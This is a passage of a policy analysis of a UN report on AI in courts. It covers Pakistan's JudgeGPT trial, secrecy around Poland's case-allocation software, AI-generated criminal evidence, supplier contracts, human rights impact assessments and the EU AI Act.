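Satterthwaite hoped that randomised trials under judicial supervision would supply some of the missing evidence, and pointed to one then under way in Pakistan (para. 50). *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reported that trial's results in July 2026. The paper quotes her at the start on what such studies could show about productivity and quality, but leaves out her next sentence, which says that they could also reveal unexpected risks.

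Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and 2.26 million cases were pending in 2024. The researchers built JudgeGPT with the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains the country's judges. Justice Shah, who wrote the *Ishfaq Ahmed* judgment, advised them. JudgeGPT runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models, which newer models have since surpassed. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and laws and passes the ten most relevant extracts to the model. The answer cites these extracts in footnotes that the judge can open.

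The trial covered 1,559 volunteers from 118 district courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. It had three arms:

| Arm | Judges | JudgeGPT | Training | Average use after 40 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT in court work | Nearly 60 logins, over 200 prompts |
| General training | 180 | Yes | General course on technology and law | About 20 logins, under 50 prompts |
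| Control | 182 | No | The same general course | None |

The three arms differ in size because judges joined in two rounds. The original plan was for about 800 judges in two groups, but 979 signed up in the first round. A random draw decided whether they received JudgeGPT with tailored training in March or September 2024. After demand grew, another 580 joined, and a second draw divided them among the three arms. Their courses ran from February to April 2025. The tailored arm therefore has all 979 judges from the first round and 218 from the second.

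The tailored course had six 90-minute lectures, with practical assignments on research, drafting and checking sources. Judges who took it used JudgeGPT far more than judges who had access but took only the general course. They also made more requests to improve or summarise text and asked fewer open-ended legal questions, which are more likely to produce invented answers. Mehmood and colleagues consider summaries a low-risk use, but Satterthwaite does not, because summaries may omit evidence (para. 54).

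About 55 per cent of the control judges who answered the follow-up survey said they often used generative AI. Judges evidently used AI even without access to the official tool, which supports Satterthwaite's call for training and guidance whatever a court decides to buy (para. 63).

#### Did courts resolve more cases?

The best-known result is a 6.3 per cent rise in resolved cases. Mehmood and colleagues obtained it by comparing districts according to the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and tailored training in March 2024. They did not compare the three arms because the court records end in December 2024, before the control group's course began. They estimate that a district with the median share, about 20 per cent, resolved 1,848 more cases in the year than it would have with no such judges. The average district resolved about 29,200.

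There are reasons to doubt the size of this effect. A random draw determined which volunteers received the tool first, but not how many judges volunteered in each district. Districts with many volunteers may have differed in other ways, although the researchers found no significant differences on the characteristics they checked. The year was also unusual, with the number of cases closed nationally rising by 50 per cent. In their original plan, the researchers aimed to study how fast courts dispose of cases, but they did not list this as a primary outcome.

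The usage records also cast doubt on the estimate. It implies that each judge with the tool resolved about 38 extra cases a month, on top of an average of 115. From March to August 2024, judges had only about ten conversations with JudgeGPT per account per month, so each conversation would have had to produce nearly four extra resolved cases. The tool may have helped, but probably by less than the estimate suggests.

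The trial also cannot show that tailored training made courts more productive than access alone, because there were no court records yet for the period when the general-training arm had JudgeGPT. It does show that training increased use.

#### Quality and cost

Mehmood and colleagues looked for signs that faster work meant worse work:

- **Appeals.** The number of appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell by less than 1 per cent in districts with more trained judges. These were appeals within the district courts. Reversals by higher courts may take years to appear.
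- **Written opinions.** An AI model compared opinions that the same judges wrote before and after the training. It preferred the later ones about 59 per cent of the time for judges with tailored training and 42 per cent for the control group. The analysis covered at most 259 judges, and one of the statistical tests could not rule out that JudgeGPT had no effect. Two Pakistani lawyers who rated a sample agreed with the model 71 per cent of the time, and with each other 73 per cent.
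- **Length, readability and bias.** The researchers found no clear change in length or readability, or in biased language about women or religion. The bias estimates were too imprecise to rule out effects in either direction.

These results are mildly reassuring, but the opinions may not be typical because judges submitted them through the course. The researchers warn in their ethics appendix that AI access without tailored training may lower the quality of opinions, but the estimate in their main results is positive, though very uncertain.

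The trial also makes it possible to compare AI with a simpler remedy, as paragraph 66(b) recommends, in this case hiring more judges. Mehmood and colleagues calculate that eight judges with JudgeGPT could do the work of ten without it, saving about $38 for each dollar spent on running the system. That figure depends on the doubtful estimate of extra cases, and no court cut posts. The calculation also leaves out the labour needed to build and maintain the tool, any climate impact, and cheaper remedies such as more clerks or standard templates. The number of active users fell from 692 in March 2025 to 234 in May 2026, although the number of accounts grew.

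#### What the trial cannot show about independence

In about a fifth of the requests, judges asked JudgeGPT to do central parts of their job, such as making the decision, supplying the reasoning or writing an order with little direction. The researchers classified what judges typed, which does not show whether judges adopted the answers. The measures of speed and quality also do not show whether the tool changed who won.

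JudgeGPT also works under instructions that judges cannot see or edit. The researchers wrote harmless ones, which tell it to help with research and drafting, follow Pakistani law, and cite only the cases supplied. But a government that controlled the instructions could bias the answers in every court at once, and it could learn from the chat logs what each judge was unsure about. Mehmood and colleagues list punitive monitoring of judges as a foreseeable misuse of their results. Their trial had the support of senior judges and the consent of those who took part, so it cannot show how well judges would keep their independence if someone who wanted to control them ran the same tool.

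## Transparency, procurement and the duties of companies

Judges who use JudgeGPT cannot see the instructions built into it, and courts that buy tools from companies may know even less about how those tools work. Satterthwaite recommends that judiciaries seek transparency about a tool's built-in assumptions and training data (para. 71(b)) and that key information about judicial AI systems be publicly available (para. 71(c)). She does not recommend that a particular output be explained to the person whose case it affected. She raises that issue only when she discusses "black boxes", systems whose workings outsiders cannot inspect.

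| Who needs the information | What they need to know | What they can do with it | Place in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court choosing a tool | Built-in assumptions and training data | Reject or adjust a biased tool | Recommended, para. 71(b) |
| The public | "Key information" about the system | Bring legal challenges, monitor the courts | Recommended, para. 71(c) |
| A litigant | How the tool reached its output in this case | Contest the output or appeal | Discussed only, paras. 12, 13, 40 and 55 |

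Suppose a court uses AI to summarise the evidence in a custody dispute. The judges know what training data the developer used, and the public knows that 5 per cent of the summaries contain a serious omission. A father who loses the case still cannot tell whether the summary of his evidence left out a teacher's favourable report. He needs to see the summary and compare it with the file.

The outputs of large language models are harder to explain. A model produces text through billions of calculations, and when asked to explain an output, it generates new text that may not match those calculations. UNESCO warned that court staff may be unable to explain an automated decision, which makes it harder to justify or appeal (para. 13). A court could still give the parties the output, the prompt, the documents the tool used and the software version. That would often be enough to expose an omission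 or an invented source.

Leaving explanation out of the recommendations can reasonably be defended: if a human judge decides independently and gives reasons, a litigant can appeal against those reasons without knowing how the software works. This defence fails if a faulty summary shaped what the judge read, because the judgment will not mention evidence that the summary left out. The parties should at least know that the judge used such a tool in their case, which a general notice on a court website would not tell them.

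### Poland's case-allocation system

Satterthwaite does not define "key information" beyond saying that its purpose is to permit legal challenges and oversight by civil society. Poland's random case-allocation system, SLPS, illustrates the information a challenger would need. The Minister of Justice developed it, and its source code is secret. Satterthwaite reports concerns about a single draw that gave 56 cases to one judge and few or none to others (para. 39).

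That result looks suspicious but does not prove a fault. In an invented draw of 100 cases among ten judges with equal chances, each judge would get about ten, and the odds of anyone getting 56 would be negligible. But an allocation program may deliberately give judges unequal chances, for example to even out earlier workloads. To tell a deliberate correction from a bug or manipulation, a challenger would need:

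- the allocation rules, including how the program treats workload, specialisation and absence;
- the data for that draw, such as which judges were available and what chance each had;
- the code of the version in use, or an independent audit of it;
- a log of the draw, including the random starting number, so that an auditor can repeat it;
- a record of every manual change before and after the draw, with the reason and the person responsible.

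Publishing every detail of a court's AI tools could help people cheat. Satterthwaite notes that sophisticated users might manipulate language models that sort cases (para. 42). For those tools, a court could show the sensitive details to an independent auditor and publish the auditor's findings. The court would have less excuse for hiding the rules of a random draw, since knowing them does not let anyone predict the result. Journalists also need access. The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA, 2025) warned in its submission to Satterthwaite that courts could themselves become a black box by limiting media scrutiny.

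A dispute over SLPS reached the Court of Justice of the European Union in case C-159/25, *Rowicz*. It began with two appeals over late payments, according to CADE's *Court of Justice of the EU faces landmark question on AI-driven judge*. The college of the Warsaw regional court, an administrative body, had released a judge from the cases, and SLPS drew a replacement. In February 2025 the regional court asked whether the resulting bench was still an independent tribunal established by law. The official notice, EUR-Lex's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Sąd Okręgowy w Warszawie (Poland)* (2025), lists the court's complaints, including the arbitrary release of the first judge, an algorithm that nobody outside could verify, uneven workloads and the lack of any remedy for the judge.

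Advocate General Spielmann, who advised the Court in March 2026, found that the main defect lay in the human decision before the draw. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-159/25, Rowicz*, his opinion is that EU law rules out legislation that lets a court body take cases from a judge without set criteria or stated reasons, but allows a random draw with safeguards against arbitrary use and interference. EU Law Radar adds that a draw after an improper removal makes the outcome look like chance. The source code would not have revealed such a removal, so the record of manual changes matters at least as much as the code.

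On 15 October 2026, the Court held that a panel drawn by the system after the first judge asked to give up the cases is an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, even if that judge cannot challenge the reassignment. Rzeczpospolita's *System Losowego Przydziału Spraw nie jest idealny* (2026) reports that the Court also wanted the system to run on transparent rules that exclude arbitrary use and unauthorised interference. This supports part of what Satterthwaite recommends, but the code that applies the rules can stay secret even when the rules are public.

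It is also doubtful that SLPS is AI. Satterthwaite discusses it alongside AI-powered allocation, but EU Law Radar points out that a random number generator is not obviously an AI system. Outsiders cannot inspect SLPS because its code is secret, whereas a neural network can be hard to understand even when its code is public. If courts had to publish information only about tools that count as AI, they could keep a program like SLPS hidden. A disclosure rule should therefore cover any software that can affect who hears a case or how it ends.

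### AI evidence in criminal trials

Secrecy can do more harm when the state uses a tool's output to convict someone. Satterthwaite wants prosecutors to avoid building a case on AI evidence unless they are confident that it has been rigorously tested, that it does not discriminate, and that the defence can meaningfully challenge it after mandatory disclosure (para. 68(a)). Prosecutors should submit, and judges should admit, only reliable AI-generated evidence (para. 68(c)). The rules of evidence should hold it to the same standard as traditional forensic methods, with no exemption for privately owned tools (para. 68(d)).

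That standard varies by country. US federal judges, for example, consider whether anyone has tested a method, how often it errs, whether other experts have reviewed it and whether the field accepts it. These are good questions about software too, but courts have not always insisted on answers. In *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009), the US National Research Council found that, apart from nuclear DNA analysis, no forensic method had been rigorously shown to consistently link evidence to a specific person or source. Requiring AI only to match a method such as bite-mark comparison would therefore set a low standard, so the rigorous testing in paragraph 68(a) is the more useful requirement.

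Satterthwaite's main example is ShotSpotter, an AI system that uses microphones to detect gunfire and estimate its location. US courts have admitted its evidence in 200 criminal cases, sometimes without a hearing on admissibility, while its developers claimed trade secret protection for the source code (para. 40). The figure, from a 2023 article by Brendan Max, indicates how readily courts have accepted the evidence, but not how often it was wrong or decided a case.

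The defence would need to know how often the system's alerts are correct, as an invented example shows. Microphones in one district pick up 1,000 loud bangs in a year, of which 100 are gunshots. The system recognises 95 of the gunshots but also labels 90 of the other 900 bangs as gunfire. Its maker could truthfully advertise that it detects 95 per cent of gunshots, yet only 95 of its 185 alerts, about half, would be correct. Such figures come from tests with known gunshots, fireworks and backfiring cars, and cannot be worked out from source code alone. The tests can also measure how far off the estimated location tends to be.

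Companies have some reason to object to revealing trade secrets, because competitors who could read their code could copy it, and companies would then have less reason to develop such tools. But a court can let the defence examine code without making it public, through a protective order that limits access to the defence's lawyers and experts and punishes leaks. Rebecca Wexler's 2018 article *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets*, which Satterthwaite cites on ShotSpotter, argues that criminal courts should not recognise any privilege for trade secrets.

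A company might offer independent testing instead. This would keep the code secret and provide error rates, but it could miss a bug that affected one recording or one version of the software. If the defence has grounds to suspect such a bug, its expert needs the code and the logs. If the company still refuses, the prosecution can proceed without the evidence. That may weaken some cases against guilty people, though police can still respond to an alert and look for shell casings and witnesses.

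Paragraph 68(d) only removes special exemptions from the rules on admissibility, so it would not by itself make a company open its code. The defence has a better argument under paragraph 68(a), which requires that AI evidence be open to meaningful challenge. But that requirement covers only AI evidence that forms the "foundation" of a case, so a prosecutor could try to avoid it by presenting a ShotSpotter alert only as corroboration.

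The recommendations are weaker still on AI that is used in an investigation but not presented at trial. Police may find a suspect through facial recognition, show a witness that person's photograph among others, and rely at trial only on the witness's choice (para. 40). Since the software looks for people who resemble the culprit, the witness may well pick an innocent lookalike. The defence cannot raise this risk if it does not know about the search. A duty to disclose any AI used to identify a suspect would give the defence that information, but Satterthwaite does not expressly recommend one.

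A judge who does not recognize a deepfake, a realistic fake recording made with AI, cannot apply a special check for AI-generated evidence (para. 41). People who have learned to expect fakes may also doubt genuine recordings.

Courts are also unsure how much an expert witness must explain. According to EU Law Radar, a court in Sofia has asked the EU Court how much of the algorithm an expert must explain after using software to produce a report, and whether that software counts as high-risk AI.

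### Contracts with AI suppliers

Courts have their best chance to secure access to this kind of information before they sign a contract. Yet on agreements with for-profit companies, Satterthwaite recommends only that states and judiciaries "proceed cautiously", because the companies may charge for services or seek to monetise court data (para. 69(b)). She is firmer in her discussion, where she says that states must keep ownership of their data and must not have to keep paying a licence fee or risk losing access to the data and custom-built systems (para. 45). She also warns of vendor lock-in, where a customer depends on one supplier because leaving would cost too much (para. 59).

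Contract terms can change how much a court depends on its supplier. Suppose a court plans four years ahead, and moving its files to a rival that charges the current price would cost 2 million euros. The existing supplier could raise its price by almost 500,000 euros a year before leaving became cheaper. If the contract obliged the supplier to hand over all files in a common format, moving might cost only 400,000 euros, and the supplier could add less than 100,000 euros a year without losing the court's business.

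A company supplying a court could use confidential filings to train a tool that predicts outcomes, then sell it to wealthy litigants. A ban on all commercial use of court data would fit badly with Satterthwaite's support for open data (para. 67(c)), since anyone can learn from published judgments. A contract could instead forbid the supplier from reusing unpublished files and leave published judgments open to everyone.

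The UN Working Group on business and human rights, another body of independent experts, dealt with AI procurement in more detail in report A/HRC/59/53. Satterthwaite cites that report on vendor lock-in. The group's chair, Lyra Jakulevičienė, presented it in June 2025, and GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025), a summary by a Geneva human rights centre, records the measures she proposed or praised:

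- human rights requirements in tenders, drawing on existing model clauses;
- training for the officials who buy AI;
- public registers of the AI systems in use;
- mandatory human rights due diligence by companies, covering their whole value chain;
- a shift in the burden of proof to AI providers when people seek redress.

A buyer can act on this list much more easily than on advice to be cautious. A public register would be an obvious way to carry out paragraph 71(c). Shifting the burden of proof would change the most. The supplier would have to show that its tool worked properly, so a litigant harmed by a biased tool would no longer have to prove a defect in a system that only the supplier can inspect. However, selling to courts would become riskier, and small suppliers might withdraw, leaving courts more dependent on large ones. Legislators could reduce that danger by shifting the burden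 only when a supplier withholds relevant information.

Good tender rules also need officials who can judge bidders' answers. According to GCHRAGD's record of the debate, Bolivia pointed to an imbalance between theoretical and practical knowledge of AI in both governments and companies.

### Human rights impact assessments

Satterthwaite recommends that businesses developing commercial AI for justice systems comply with the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, including by carrying out human rights impact assessments and remedying harm (para. 70(a)). The Human Rights Council endorsed these non-binding Principles in 2011, and states can write parts of them into law. An assessment based on them could go as follows for an invented tool that transcribes criminal hearings:

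1. **Describe the use.** A wrong word matters more in the transcript of a confession than in a hearing about dates.
2. **Find out who could suffer harm, and consult them.** They might include defendants with strong regional accents, witnesses with speech impairments and people who speak through interpreters.
3. **Look for the harm.** The company compares error rates between these groups, using recordings from noisy courtrooms.
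4. **Rank the risks.** It considers how grave each harm is, how many people it affects and how hard it is to undo. Wrongful conviction comes before delay.
5. **Act on the findings.** The company might improve the tool, mark uncertain words for checking or refuse to sell it for some hearings.
6. **Monitor and report.** It tracks errors after release and publishes what it finds.
7. **Remedy the harm.** If a fault has altered transcripts, the company corrects them and tells the courts, so that the people affected can appeal.

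A company has an interest in finding few problems with its own product, and paragraph 70(a) does not call for an independent check. The company may also not know how a court will use the tool, which partly determines the risk. Yet Satterthwaite does not explicitly ask courts or states for a human rights impact assessment, although the consultation and pilots in paragraph 71(b) address some of the same issues. It would be better if the company assessed the product and the court assessed its own use of it. Principle 6 of the Guiding Principles says that states should promote respect for human rights by the companies they do business with. A court could do this by accepting bids only from companies that have completed an assessment.

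The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides duties between suppliers and public bodies in roughly this way. It classes AI that helps judges research facts and law, or apply the law to a case, as high-risk. Recital 61, which EU Law Radar quotes, gives the reason as "the risks of potential biases, errors and opacity". Suppliers of such tools must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical documentation and explain the tool's limits to the user. Public bodies must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use one. Unlike Satterthwaite's recommendations, the Act also provides for people to get an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision that significantly affects them.

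The duties on suppliers and courts do not apply yet. An amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the first are now due to start on 2 December 2027 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The high-risk class also excludes purely ancillary administrative tasks, such as anonymising judgments. A government might argue that case allocation is one of these tasks, even though biased allocation could decide who hears a case against that government.

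### Cheaper tools for small firms and public interest lawyers

Even tools that work well create unfairness when only one side can afford them. Specialist research tools often cost so much that only big law firms buy them, while other lawyers rely on free or cheap models that may be less accurate (para. 42). Satterthwaite therefore recommends that bar associations, states and technology companies "consider" offering subsidised or free specialist tools to smaller firms and public interest lawyers (para. 70(b)).

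Satterthwaite's model is the Paris Bar, which offers subsidised or free legal AI tools to solo lawyers and two-person firms. She relies on the bar's own submission and gives no figures for cost, uptake or results. The size limit is easy to check, but it excludes a three-lawyer firm that does mostly legal aid work. Basing eligibility on the share of legal aid clients would fit the purpose better but would require more paperwork.

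Some evidence suggests that access helps. In a 2025 field study by Colleen Chien and Miriam Kim, 90 per cent of legal aid professionals with free access to AI tools reported higher productivity (para. 38). They used the tools for tasks such as confirming research, drafting cease-and-desist letters and putting documents into simple language. These self-reports do not show whether clients won more often or the offices served more people.

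Free tools would still leave large differences between the parties. Businesses that go to court often can train specialist AI on large volumes of private settlement data (para. 42), and a small firm with a subsidy would have nothing comparable. A technology company may also end a free offer once lawyers depend on it. A bar association that buys for hundreds of small firms could negotiate a fixed price for several years and the right to move files elsewhere, terms that a lawyer working alone would struggle to get.
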